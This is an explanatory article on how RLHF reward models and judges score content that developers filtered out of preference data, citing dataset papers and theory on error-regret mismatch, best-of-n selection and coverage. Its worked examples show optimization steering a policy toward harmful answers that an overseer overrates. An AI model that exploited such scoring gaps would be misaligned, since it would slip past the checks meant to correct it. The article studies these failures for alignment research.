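# How reward models score content that was removed from their training data

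## Reward models, judges and the content they never see

A reward model is a neural network that takes in a prompt and a response and returns one number, an estimate of how much people would like that response. Developers use these numbers to train chatbots in a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The reward model learns from examples of people choosing between responses, and developers often delete sensitive material, such as sexual or violent text, from those examples before training. The model still returns a number for the kind of text that was deleted, even though its training included no examples to check that number against.

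RLHF is one of several training stages, and some tasks don't need it. Where a program can check an answer, as in much of mathematics and coding, developers can train on the result of the check. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, treats such checks as a complement to learned rewards because they do not capture helpfulness, safety or tone. Most sensitive content depends on learned rewards, since no program can check whether an answer to a question about self-harm, for example, is a good one.

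### From preference pairs to a score

Reward models are trained on preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, two responses, and a label marking the better one. Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a dataset of conversations with 1,500 people in 75 countries. Someone asked who the South African president was. One language model answered "Jacob Zuma"; another named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source, and the person preferred the second answer. A language model can supply the label instead of a person, which is much cheaper, but any distortion in that model's judgement then enters the training data.

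To turn pairs into scores, developers start from a base model, a language model that has already learned to predict text from a very large corpus (pretraining) and usually to follow instructions as well. They attach a small linear layer, which converts the network's internal state at the end of the response into a single number. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook that shares its title with the survey, gives this as the most common design. Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952, then assumes that the probability of preferring one response depends only on the gap between the two scores:

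$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here y_c is the chosen response and y_r the rejected one. The Bradley-Terry loss, which training makes as small as possible on average over the dataset, is the negative logarithm of that probability:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big)$$

If the two responses have equal scores, the formula gives each a 50% chance of winning and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen response leads by two points, its chance is 88% and the loss falls to 0.13. If it trails by two points, the loss is 2.13. Training therefore widens the gap in favour of the chosen response, and adjusts scores most on the pairs the model still ranks in the wrong order.

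The loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two paired responses. As Lambert points out, adding ten to every score changes nothing. Because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, one could even add a different constant for each prompt without changing the loss. The scores have no natural zero, so a score of 0.3 means little without the scores of other responses to the same prompt. The loss is also computed only over pairs in the dataset, but the linear layer outputs a score for any text, and that score doesn't indicate whether any training pair resembled the text.

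### Judges

A judge is a language model that grades or compares responses, usually in words. The simplest kind needs only instructions, not extra training. Lambert reprints a well-known set of instructions from MT-Bench, an early test of chatbots. The model must act as an impartial judge, weigh qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, and ignore the length and order of the two answers. It must then give a brief explanation and end with a code for A, B or a tie.

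Developers can also train a judge on preference pairs, and the result is usually called a generative reward model. *GRAM* (2025) compares this design with the scalar reward model. The scalar model scores each response separately and learns through the Bradley-Terry loss, while the generative model takes both responses together and predicts a label token. Some generative reward models write at length before giving a verdict. In *RightDiff*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a judge to list the differences between two responses, mark which ones matter, derive criteria from those, and grade each response before choosing.

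None of these designs has displaced the others. The larger *RightDiff* judge averaged 81.1% accuracy over two benchmarks, against 79.1% for the best scalar model in the comparison and 79.6% for GPT-4o prompted with instructions alone. The scalar model scored higher on one of the two benchmarks, 90.4% to 86.1%. The prompted judges date from 2024, so newer ones may well do better.

For missing content, the source of a judge's training data matters more than the judge's accuracy. Chen and colleagues drew their pairs from public preference collections, including one assembled for scalar reward models, so content missing from such a collection can affect both scalar reward models and trained judges. A prompted judge has no preference dataset for the task. Its gaps come from whatever its developer left out when training the underlying language model, although its prompt can include instructions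 for treating a given kind of text. Reward models, judges and safety classifiers (models that sort text into allowed and disallowed) are all overseers when their output trains, ranks or checks another model.

### How a policy trains on the scores

The other model is the policy, a language model. In each round of training, the policy writes responses to prompts from a dataset. The reward model scores the responses, and an optimizer adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. This repeats for thousands of rounds or more.

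Because the scores are only estimates, developers usually add a KL penalty, a cost on how far the policy moves from its starting point. They keep a frozen copy of the original policy and compare how probable each model makes the text that the new policy writes. The average logarithm of that ratio is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, and the training objective subtracts a multiple of it, β, from the score. Lambert calls this the most popular way of restraining the optimizer as of 2026. The policy that does best under the penalized objective has a known form:

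$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x, y)/\beta}$$

The formula multiplies the probability that the frozen copy gives to a response by the exponential of the score divided by β. With β at 0.2, one extra point of score makes a response about 148 times more likely relative to a rival. So the penalty discourages unusual responses without forbidding them, and a rare kind of response can become common if its score is high enough. A point that the reward model awards in error has the same effect as a point for real quality.

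Best-of-n sampling uses the reward model's scores without further training. The policy generates n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the system keeps the one with the highest score. The method can only select responses that the policy already generates, but Liu and colleagues warn that a larger n also makes it easier to find a response that the reward model has overrated.

### How content goes missing

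A removed region is a class of prompts or responses that developers deliberately deleted from an overseer's training data. Content can go missing from the data in several ways, and the resulting gaps differ.

A filter on prompts removes both the prompt and every reply to it. If developers drop all prompts about making weapons, the reward model's training data contains no answers on the subject, good or bad, and no refusals.

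A filter that removes only responses leaves the prompts in place. Suppose a dataset keeps a request for an explicit love scene but loses every response that contains one. Removing a response also removes its pair, so the remaining pairs compare only tame responses, such as a polite refusal with a curt one or a discreet scene with a plot summary. The reward model learns to rank these responses, but no pair indicates where the explicit scene would rank among them.

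Items also drop out because annotators skipped them or disagreed. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical case, in which three to five people compared each pair of responses and could mark both as invalid. The researchers excluded those labels, then dropped 10% of tasks because the ratings were too far apart and another 22% of samples because the average preference was near zero. A standard measure of agreement between annotators rose from 0.49 to 0.88. This filtering is sound if the aim is clean labels, but it raises agreement by discarding the contested cases. It doesn't target any topic, so it fits the definition of a removed region only loosely. It would remove a disproportionate share of a sensitive subject only if annotators skipped or disagreed about that subject more than others, which seems likely for some subjects and is worth measuring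 for any of them.

The last route is through the base model. Developers may filter its pretraining corpus, and the reward model then starts from a network trained on little or none of the removed kind of content. There is good evidence that preference training does not overwrite what the base model learned. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, the model built on Google's Gemma gave its top scores to variants of "Love", while the one built on Meta's Llama gave them to "Freedom". Across ten reward models, the difference was of medium size. The researchers traced it to the word probabilities of the pretrained models and reproduced it when they trained their own reward models with identical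 data and settings. The study does not test removal, since love and freedom are rarely censored subjects, but it makes it plausible that a gap in pretraining carries through to the scores.

Every training set has little data on some topics. Few preference pairs concern Faroese grammar, for example, because few people ask about it. When content is deliberately removed with a word list, a classifier or a written policy, whoever removed it can in principle run the same filter again to see what it catches. The boundary is still only partly known, because classifiers make mistakes and annotators who skip a task may not say why. Deliberate removal also leaves less to learn from. A rare topic usually has a few examples, whereas a filter is meant to remove them all, and any that remain are poor representatives of the rest because they are the ones the filter failed to recognize.

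The gap also tends to lie where mistakes do serious harm, since that is often why the content looked sensitive. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), an early research programme for the method, described the general problem well before chatbots were in wide use. Machine-learning models usually predict well only on inputs like those they trained on, but a reward model has to be accurate about behaviour the policy has never tried, partly so that it can steer the policy away from it. Some outcomes are so bad that the policy must learn to avoid them without ever producing them. The paper has no principled solution, but it suggests detecting unfamiliar inputs and handing them to a person, or widening the training data to cover all the relevant cases. A developer who removes a kind of content from the training data gives up the second option for that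 content, at least for the time being.

### Gaps in prompts and gaps in responses

A reward model's input consists of a prompt and a response, and either can be unfamiliar. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) distinguishes "prompt shift" from "response shift". Prompt shift occurs, for example, when developers train a reward model on one domain and use it to label prompts from another. In response shift, the prompts stay the same but a different or updated model writes the responses. *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (2023) measured accuracy and calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right) under each kind of shift and under both together.

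The same division applies to removed data, since deleting prompts leaves a gap on the prompt side and deleting responses leaves one on the response side. Annotator filters can create either kind of gap. Wang and colleagues, for example, excluded pairs in which both responses were hopeless, which leaves fewer comparisons among very bad responses, whatever the prompt. A gap in the base model's pretraining data affects both sides.

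The distinction matters because optimization cannot lead the policy to a prompt-side gap. In RLHF the prompts come from a dataset, and in Lambert's derivation of the training method, the distribution of starting prompts does not depend on the policy's parameters. A prompt-side gap therefore has no effect until someone else supplies a prompt that falls in it. That could be a developer who adds a new domain to the training set, or a user, if the overseer also checks a deployed chatbot.

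The policy writes the responses, and Liu and colleagues note that optimization can move it towards outputs that were "rare or entirely absent" in the preference data. Suppose the reward model scores some removed kind of response too highly, and the policy produces one by chance. The high score makes similar responses more likely, so the next round contains more of them. If the reward model scores the removed kind too low, the policy writes less of it, and the error may go unnoticed because there are few examples to reveal it. A policy can therefore drift by itself towards responses missing from the data, but not towards missing prompts, because it doesn't write the prompts. This applies less strictly to long conversations and to agents that use tools, where the policy's earlier output becomes part of what it reads next, though it still doesn't choose the opening request.

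If a response contains removed content, the overseer will still score it, though no training pair determines what the score should be. The score could be neutral, which, for scores without a natural zero, can only mean that the overseer ranks removed content neither above nor below the alternatives on average. It could follow the leanings of the base model, as the scores for "Love" and "Freedom" did. Or it could be wrong in a systematic direction, because the overseer may have learned a rule from the remaining data, such as favouring a refusal whatever the request, that fails in the same way each time it is applied to removed content.

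## What is removed from reward datasets, and why

Most of what outsiders know about removed content comes from the papers that accompany public datasets. Companies that keep their preference data private disclose much less. Meta, for example, reported only that it had used over a million comparisons for its Llama 2 model (Wang, Dong et al., *HelpSteer2*, 2024). The HelpSteer2 dataset belongs to a series from the chipmaker Nvidia, whose researchers describe their deletions in some detail.

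### The HelpSteer datasets

More than 95% of the prompts in HelpSteer2 came from ShareGPT, a site where people share their ChatGPT conversations. Wang and colleagues removed prompts that a language detector classed as non-English or that contained recognizable code, because their thousand or so US annotators could not judge either. They kept what users had written but replaced ChatGPT's replies with ones from an in-house model, because ChatGPT's terms of use might restrict the dataset. Annotators skipped tasks that contained personal details such as names and email addresses.

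Annotators also marked each response as safe or unsafe. The unsafe category covered hate speech, sexually explicit text, violence, illegal activity, curse words and stereotypes. In one example from the guidelines, a person asks how to prevent and treat eczema. One response lists moisturizers and creams. The other fails the safety check because it blames the disease on a tainted soul and recommends spiritual guidance. HelpSteer2-Preference (Wang et al.) states in its ethics statement that the collection effort excluded all such unsafe content. But a pair like this is useful for training a reward model because it shows a sensible answer being preferred to a harmful one. Deleting the pair removes an example of a harmful response, even though the prompt is harmless.

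For the next dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) moved the filtering to before annotation. They used "a combination of automated and manual approaches" to remove tasks whose prompts or responses contained profanity, harmful or illegal content, bias and stereotypes, or personal information. Annotators then had a list of eleven kinds of task to skip, up from four in HelpSteer2. Some additions are practical, such as questions about events after July 2024. Others concern sensitive subjects: requests for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice, for word-for-word copyrighted text, and for unsafe content.

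These rules apply whatever the user's intent. Annotators had to skip a novelist's question about how a character might build a bomb to escape from prison, and a request for a dialogue between a psychologist and a patient who self-harms. They also had to skip "What should I do if I'm feeling depressed or suicidal?", which the guidelines list as a request for high-risk advice. The removed content therefore includes questions that call for a careful answer as well as questions that a chatbot should refuse.

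Over the same period, Nvidia closed two of the older gaps, which came from limits in annotators' skills, by recruiting people with software engineering experience and others fluent in particular languages. Code and non-English tasks now make up about 42% of the 40,476 samples. Nvidia chose to keep the gap in sensitive content, and the longer list of tasks to skip probably widened it.

### Deletions that look like cleaning

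Other rules remove data regardless of its subject. HelpSteer2-Preference let annotators choose "neither response is valid" when both responses were so bad that picking a winner seemed pointless. It gives the example of someone asking what time it is in Singapore when it is 1pm in San Francisco. One response says 8pm and the other 10pm, but the right answer is 4am or 5am the next day. HelpSteer2-Preference removed only the ratings that chose this option, while HelpSteer3-Preference removed the whole sample if even one annotator chose it. If each annotator independently had a 5% chance of choosing it, the HelpSteer3-Preference rule would remove 14% of samples with three annotators and 23% with five.

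This removes examples of choosing between two bad answers, which reward models have to do. Early in training, or on a hard prompt, a policy may write only bad responses, and the reward model still ranks them. For example, every response to a question about painkillers might be wrong, but one is merely vague and another recommends a fatal dose. A dataset without such pairs contains little evidence that the second is much worse.

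HelpSteer2-Preference removed 10% of tasks and 22% of samples because annotators disagreed. Annotators compared two responses on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), and the researchers kept the three closest ratings for each task. They dropped the task if those three ratings spanned more than two points. For example, if four annotators gave −3, −1, 2 and 3, the closest three are −1, 2 and 3, which span four points. The researchers also dropped samples whose average rating rounded to zero, such as −1, −1 and 1, even though two of those three ratings favored the first response. After filtering, 6,766 training pairs remained. The published percentages cover the whole dataset, so they do not show whether contested subjects lost more data than others.

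### Datasets built from harmful content

Some researchers collect harmful content on purpose. In 2022 Anthropic released red-team data, conversations in which paid participants tried to provoke its chatbots into harmful replies. BeaverTails has over 330,000 prompt-response pairs with safety labels, according to *CHASE* (2026), a study of automated attacks on chatbots. PKU-SafeRLHF has more than 30,000 conversations with separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness, and *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) describes the dataset's 0-to-3 severity scale.

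These collections contain what HelpSteer leaves out, but the people who reuse them often filter them again. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), for example, combined 92,840 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness. It used GPT-4o-mini to judge every response and kept only the 10,931 pairs (11.8%) in which the preferred response was safe and the rejected one unsafe.

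Most of the pairs that the researchers deleted from PKU-SafeRLHF were choices between two unsafe responses. The dataset's annotators had marked the safer of two responses, which need not be safe, and GPT-4o-mini judged 82.2% of the preferred responses unsafe. The published percentages imply that both responses were unsafe in about 82% of the pairs. The researchers treat these labels as noise, and some clearly are. In one pair, the prompt asks how to hide a licence plate in order to steal petrol, and the response marked safer gives a suggestion while the other doesn't. The filter makes sense for teaching a policy to give safe answers. However, a reward model trained on the remaining pairs would learn to score safe responses above unsafe ones, but would get no examples of one unsafe response being worse than another.

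*CHASE* started with unsafe prompts from BeaverTails, many of which were statements or opinions, and discarded these to keep requests that a chatbot could act on. This filter would probably remove a hateful remark with no question attached, although real users do write such remarks.

Combining datasets can also reduce coverage without deleting much. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) lists the contents of RLHFlow, a popular mixture of about 796,000 samples. RLHFlow includes only the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. Its only component devoted to safety, PKU-SafeRLHF, supplies 26,874 samples, or 3.4% of the mixture.

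More recent reward models often inherit earlier filters. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes an Nvidia reward model trained on 82,000 pairs from sources that include HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), Nvidia trained a generative reward model on HelpSteer3, a "synthetic safety blend", and part of a public collection of human votes. HelpSteer3 had removed safety data, and the blend added some back. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reuses that combination. Synthetic examples can fill part of the gap, but they reflect what their makers expected users to ask. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) uses a much larger dataset of 40 million pairs, of which people and language-model judges curated 26 million. The curation aims at quality, and its effect on particular subjects is hard to predict.

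Filtering test data can hide gaps in training data. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark for reward models, removed prompts that assign a role or contain the word "imagine", and prompts with characters outside a short list. The request for a dialogue between a psychologist and a patient, which HelpSteer3's annotators had to skip, begins with "Imagine". A reward model trained without such requests could therefore still do well on the benchmark, because the benchmark lacks them too.

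### The stated reasons

| Dataset or study | What the researchers removed | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | Non-English and code prompts | Annotators lacked the skills |
| HelpSteer2 | ChatGPT's replies | Licensing |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | "Neither valid" ratings, wide disagreement, near-ties | No meaningful winner, or an uncertain label |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | Unsafe and personal content | Misuse, risk to annotators |
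| HelpSteer3-Preference | Requests for word-for-word copyrighted text | Possible breach of copyright |
| *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* | All pairs except safe over unsafe | Unreliable labels |
| *CHASE* | Unsafe statements and opinions | Not requests a chatbot can act on |
| *RMGAP* (test data) | Role-play and non-English prompts | Confounding factors |

The most direct reason to filter text before people read it is concern for annotators. Wang and colleagues write that they foresaw no particular risks to annotators because they had already removed potentially unsafe material. Their second reason is misuse, since anyone can download the dataset and train a model on it. Both reasons apply to harmful responses, but much less to a question from someone who feels depressed, which the guidelines exclude under a separate heading. The guidelines call advice on such questions "high-risk"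 without explaining who bears the risk. Legal liability is a plausible motive, but the researchers do not state it.

Privacy rules remove less than one might expect. HelpSteer3's annotators could keep a request about a famous or imaginary person, but had to skip those with real addresses, phone numbers or device identifiers. Few people would object to this exclusion, and a reward model can probably learn how to treat real addresses from invented ones.

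Licensing also limits which models' responses appear in reward datasets. All 17 models used to generate responses for HelpSteer3 had terms permitting commercial use, and Nvidia used only a "commercially-friendly" part of the public votes for Nemotron 3 Nano. A reward model trained on these data is therefore trained on few or no responses, on any subject, from models with restrictive terms. If those models handle sensitive requests in a distinctive way, the training data contain few or no examples of it.

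The table doesn't list reputation as a reason for removing data, though it probably plays a part. The closest example is a filter described in *Nemotron 3 Nano*, which applies to the examples that teach the chatbot to respond, not to the reward data. Nvidia found that some of the models it used to generate text had produced nationalistic narratives, and removed every example that matched patterns such as "our nation/party" or "our values". A company could have good reasons for this besides avoiding embarrassment, such as accuracy. The pattern "our values" would also match text that isn't nationalistic, such as many mission statements.

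### How the filters err

A written policy describes what developers meant to remove, but what is actually removed depends on the word lists, classifiers and people that apply it. The best evidence on their mistakes comes from filters for pretraining data and from guardrails, which are safety classifiers that check a chatbot's inputs and outputs. Error rates may well differ on preference data, which consists of prompts and responses, but the tools are similar.

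For *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025), Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and tested seven filters on English web pages that mentioned named people. The filters often flagged different text. One toxicity classifier flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that another flagged. One word list mostly matched sexual terms, while the other mostly matched terms associated with racism and misogyny, although its five most frequent matches included "married to". All five filters designed to detect harm removed mentions of Western women at a higher rate than mentions of Western men, although the rates were low. The sexual word list, for example, removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of the mentions of Western men.

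The other two filters select for quality by removing documents that don't resemble a trusted source. The one modelled on Wikipedia removed 15% of sentences but kept about nine in ten of those the harm filters had flagged. Developers who rely on a quality filter for safety may therefore lose a lot of ordinary text and keep most of the harmful text.

A later audit, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), compared filters with human judgement by having two linguistics students decide whether to remove each of 500 sentences. The students would have kept 88.5% of the sentences flagged by pretraining filters and 91.3% of those flagged by guardrails. These figures overstate the general error rate, perhaps by a lot, because the researchers deliberately picked many sentences on which the systems disagreed. The students also sometimes disagreed with each other.

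One filter wrongly flagged a description of how doctors examine warts, and all four missed an advert for cannabis sweets. The three guardrails were also tested on 257,210 sentences that no filter had flagged, and each classified between 3,921 and 10,800 of them as unsafe. Some of these would be false alarms, but Meta's guardrail mostly flagged sentences for privacy and intellectual property, which the filters were not designed to detect.

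Filters also flag text about some groups of people more often than text about others. Among sentences that at least one filter had caught, Meta's guardrail marked 38.1% of those mentioning transgender people as unsafe, compared with 21.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. If a similar tool screened preference data, it would probably remove many ordinary questions about transgender people along with the abusive ones. The reward model would then be trained on less data about how to answer the ordinary questions, even though nobody had intended to remove the subject.

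Even a fairly accurate filter can remove more harmless text than harmful text when harmful text is rare. Suppose that 2% of prompts are harmful, and that the filter catches 80% of these but also flags 3% of the harmless prompts. Out of 10,000 prompts, it removes 160 harmful ones and 294 harmless ones, and leaves 40 harmful ones in the data.

Outsiders can rarely check how far this has happened. Stranisci and Hardmeier found that recent technical reports tend to describe pretraining data filters in general terms, and that most developers release neither the code nor the filtered results. Without at least one of these, outsiders can't compare what a filter removed with what it was meant to remove.

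## What theory says about scores where there is no training data

The Bradley-Terry loss is computed only on the pairs in the dataset, so many scoring rules can fit a filtered dataset equally well and still give completely different scores to the deleted content. Theory can describe the range of possible rules and how a policy would behave if it trained on a bad one, but it is much worse at predicting which rule a real reward model will learn.

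### Why the loss leaves the score open

Suppose that only two properties of a response matter to people, how detailed it is and whether it is hazardous, and that the true reward is

$$r^*(x, y) = \text{detail} - 3 \times \text{hazard}$$

The reward model has to learn a weight for each property, w_d for detail and w_h for hazard. A filter has deleted every hazardous response, so hazard is 0 in every training item. For any pair, the gradient of the loss with respect to the hazard weight is

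$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_h} = -(1 - P)\,(\text{hazard}_c - \text{hazard}_r) = 0$$

where P is the probability that the model gives to the correct label, and c and r mark the chosen and rejected responses. Training brings w_d close to its true value of 1 and leaves w_h at its initial value. More pairs would make w_d more accurate, but they would do nothing for w_h.

When someone asks for something dangerous, the reward model compares a harmful answer (detail 2, hazard 1) with a refusal (detail 0.5, hazard 0). The true rewards are −1 and 0.5, so people would prefer the harmful answer with probability 0.18. If w_h started at 0, the model scores the two answers 2 and 0.5 and predicts a probability of 0.82. The model correctly learned that people like detail, but its training pairs included no exceptions.

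Other initial weights give other results, and all of them fit the training data equally well:

| Initial hazard weight | Hazardous answer beats an equally detailed harmless one | Harmful answer beats the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| −3 (correct, inherited from the base model) | 5% | 18% |
| 0 (neutral) | 50% | 82% |
| +1 (inverted) | 73% | 92% |

The model in the middle row gives hazard zero weight, but it still scores the harmful answer above the refusal because the harmful answer has more detail. The initial weight would have to be −1.5 just to produce a tie, so a base model that supplied half the right weight would still not rank the refusal first. Experiments with real reward models have measured inversions like the one in the bottom row, as the next section describes. Many training recipes also include weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step. That would pull w_h towards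 0, weakening a good inherited weight as well as a bad one.

In a real reward model, the final layer reads thousands of features (4,096 in Meta's LLaMA 7B, for example), and few of them have a simple meaning. The same argument holds for combinations of features. As Liu and colleagues note, preference pairs can identify only the directions in feature space that change the difference between two scores. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, give a bound on the error of the learned weights θ̂ that makes this precise. With n pairs and d features, and with probability at least 1 − δ,

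$$\|\hat\theta - \theta^*\|_{\Sigma} \le C \sqrt{\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here θ* is the vector of true weights, C is a constant, and Σ is a matrix measuring how much the two responses in a pair differ along each direction. The left-hand side scales each error in proportion to that variation. If the pairs never differ along some direction, an error in that direction adds nothing to the left-hand side, so the bound holds however wrong the weight is.

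Only differences between the two responses in a pair determine a weight. If both responses in every pair were equally hazardous, the dataset would constrain w_h no more than one with no hazardous responses.

### How selection finds rare errors

Suppose that one in 1,000 of a policy's responses falls in a region that the reward model overrates, and that the reward model scores this region above everything else. Without selection, users would get such a response 0.1% of the time. Best-of-n returns one whenever the batch contains one, which has probability

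$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^n$$

This is about 1% for n = 10, 10% for n = 100 and 63% for n = 1,000.

The KL divergence between best-of-n and the original policy stays fairly small. The usual formula is log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 1.4 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) for n = 10 and 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. This hundredfold increase in n adds 4.5 nats and makes the overrated response about 63 times more likely. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula, which earlier papers had assumed was exact, is an upper bound. If a policy has only two possible responses, each equally likely, the true divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats. The formula is nearly exact when the policy is very unlikely to write the same response twice in a batch, as is the case for most long answers.

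The calculation assumes that the overrated region has the highest scores. Beirami and colleagues' formula for the probability that best-of-n selects any particular response shows how much this assumption matters. If 1% of ordinary responses score higher than the region, best-of-100 selects from the region 3.5% of the time, but best-of-1,000 does so less than once in 30,000 times, because a batch that large almost always contains one of the higher-scoring ordinary responses. Selecting from large batches is therefore most dangerous where the error raises the score of removed content above that of the best legitimate content. In the two-feature example with w_h at 0, this happens whenever the most detailed answers are the hazardous ones.

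Training a policy on the scores has a similar effect. For example, a policy might initially refuse the dangerous request 999 times in 1,000 and otherwise give the harmful answer. When w_h is 0, the harmful answer scores 1.5 points higher than the refusal. Optimizing the policy with a KL penalty of β = 0.2 then multiplies the odds of the harmful answer by e^7.5, or about 1,800, so the policy gives that answer 64% of the time. Under the true reward, the same optimization would reduce the harmful answer to about one response in 1.8 million.

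A small average error therefore does little to limit how much true reward best-of-n sampling can lose. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that, in the worst case, this loss grows at least in proportion to the reward model's typical error times the square root of n. Going from 10 samples to 1,000 multiplies that minimum loss by ten. Testing on held-out pairs from the same filtered dataset won't reveal errors on the removed content, because those pairs don't contain it.

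### Low error and high regret

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, studied when an accurate reward model guarantees a good policy. They measure a reward model's error as the average gap between its scores and the true reward over the training distribution, as a fraction of the reward's range. A policy's regret is how far its true reward falls short of the best possible, on a scale from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst. They call a training distribution safe if optimizing every reward model with error below some limit ε produces a policy with regret below some limit L. Error-regret mismatch occurs when a reward model has low error but its optimal policy has high regret.

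If the training distribution gives every possible response to every prompt some probability, a small enough ε makes the distribution safe. For a chatbot that gives one response per prompt, the guarantee requires ε to be no more than about 0.7 times L times the probability of the rarest prompt-response pair. If that probability is one in a billion and L is 0.1, the reward model's average error has to be below one part in ten billion. In a removed region the smallest probability is zero, so no ε is small enough.

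Fluri and colleagues also prove that a data distribution is unsafe if some policy has regret of at least L and its responses have a combined probability below ε in the training data. The proof starts from the true reward and raises the scores of those responses until the policy looks optimal. Because the responses are so rare in the data, the average error stays under ε. If a developer removes content completely, its combined probability is zero, so the condition holds for any ε, provided the removed content includes responses bad enough to give a policy regret of at least L.

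The condition covers everything the policy does. A general chatbot with a gap on a few topics might not meet it, because bad answers on those topics alone may not produce high average regret. But the result applies fully to the subset of prompts where removed content is a possible response.

Training data can also have gaps when nobody has removed anything. In one example from the researchers, a chatbot's reward model has learned to penalize instructions for building a bomb. The same instructions could be written in any language or style, even with a cat emoji in place of every space, and at least one style will be too rare for the training data to constrain its score. If there are at least 1/ε bad policies that have no responses in common, every training distribution is unsafe, because there isn't enough probability to cover them all. With ε at 1%, a hundred such styles would be enough.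 Greater accuracy on the training distribution helps with these accidental gaps, at least in principle, but is irrelevant for a region that was removed.

Regularization, such as a KL penalty, improves the guarantees but doesn't remove the problem. When the training distribution covers everything and ε is small enough, the optimized policy will have lower regret than the starting policy, unless the starting policy was already optimal under the penalty. When coverage is poor, mismatch can still occur, but the bad behaviour has to be rarer in the data, with the threshold falling from ε to ε/(1 + C), where C is a constant that depends on the penalty, among other things. Behaviour that was completely removed from the data has a frequency of zero, so it falls below both thresholds.

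The researchers prove a separate theorem for standard RLHF, with Bradley-Terry preferences and a KL penalty. They assume that the reference policy (the frozen copy of the model from before training) wrote the responses in the preference data. The training distribution is unsafe if every prompt has at least one bad response that the reference policy is sufficiently unlikely to write.

Deletion weakens the KL penalty in a way that this theorem doesn't cover. In the theorem, bad responses are rare in the data because the reference policy rarely writes them, so the penalty at least discourages them. But a filter can remove responses that the reference policy writes often. Suppose the reference policy gives the harmful answer 20% of the time, and the developer deletes all of those answers before training the reward model. Moving entirely to harmful answers gives a KL divergence of log 5, or 1.6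 nats, which at β = 0.2 is a penalty of 0.32 points. That is much smaller than the harmful answer's 1.5-point lead in the two-feature example. The KL penalty measures distance from the reference policy, whose responses can be very different from the filtered data that the reward model trained on.

How well the penalty protects also depends on how the errors are distributed. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) showed that when extreme errors are sufficiently rare ("light-tailed"), relaxing the KL penalty lets optimal policies reach arbitrarily high true utility. When extreme errors are more common ("heavy-tailed"), some policies reach arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the original model. The reward models they measured looked light-tailed, which makes runaway scores less of a worry. But a removed region can cause trouble even without runaway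 scores. In the example above, an error of a few points was enough.

Fluri and colleagues' results all describe the worst case. One bad reward model is enough to make a distribution unsafe, even if training would almost never produce that model. The researchers acknowledge this, expect deep learning to do better, and call their results "weak evidence" that current methods are too immature for high-stakes use. That assessment seems right for reward models in general. The results are more worrying for removed regions, because the two-feature example requires only an initial weight of zero, not an unusual reward model.

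### Coverage coefficients

Offline reinforcement learning studies how to learn a policy from a fixed dataset alone. Its guarantees usually include a coverage coefficient, which measures how well the data represent what a policy does. A common version compares how often the best policy takes each action in each situation with how often that combination appears in the data. *Pessimistic Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes this as a density ratio, which reaches its minimum of 1 when the best policy produced the data.

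Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, apply the idea to reward models. Let D_train be the distribution of prompts and responses in the reward model's training data, and D_π the distribution that the policy produces. Their coefficient is

$$\mathcal{C} = \sqrt{1 + \chi^2(D_\pi \,\|\, D_{\text{train}})} = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{D_{\text{train}}}\left[\left(\frac{D_\pi}{D_{\text{train}}}\right)^2\right]}$$

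where χ² is the chi-squared divergence, another measure of how far apart two distributions are. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the gap between the policy's average learned reward and its average true reward is at most 𝒞 times the reward model's root-mean-square error on the training distribution.

Suppose that sensitive text makes up 1% of the training data and half of what the policy writes, and that the two distributions are otherwise alike. Then 𝒞 is about 5, and a training error of 0.05 could become an error of 0.25 in the policy's average reward. If sensitive text is 0.01% of the training data, 𝒞 is about 50 and the bound is 2.5, which is useless because the error can't be more than 1. At 0%, the formula divides by zero and 𝒞 is infinite.

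The condition that fails is absolute continuity, which requires that the policy never produce text to which the training distribution gives zero probability. The proof needs this condition because it reweights training examples to resemble the policy's output, and reweighting cannot supply a kind of text that the training data lack.

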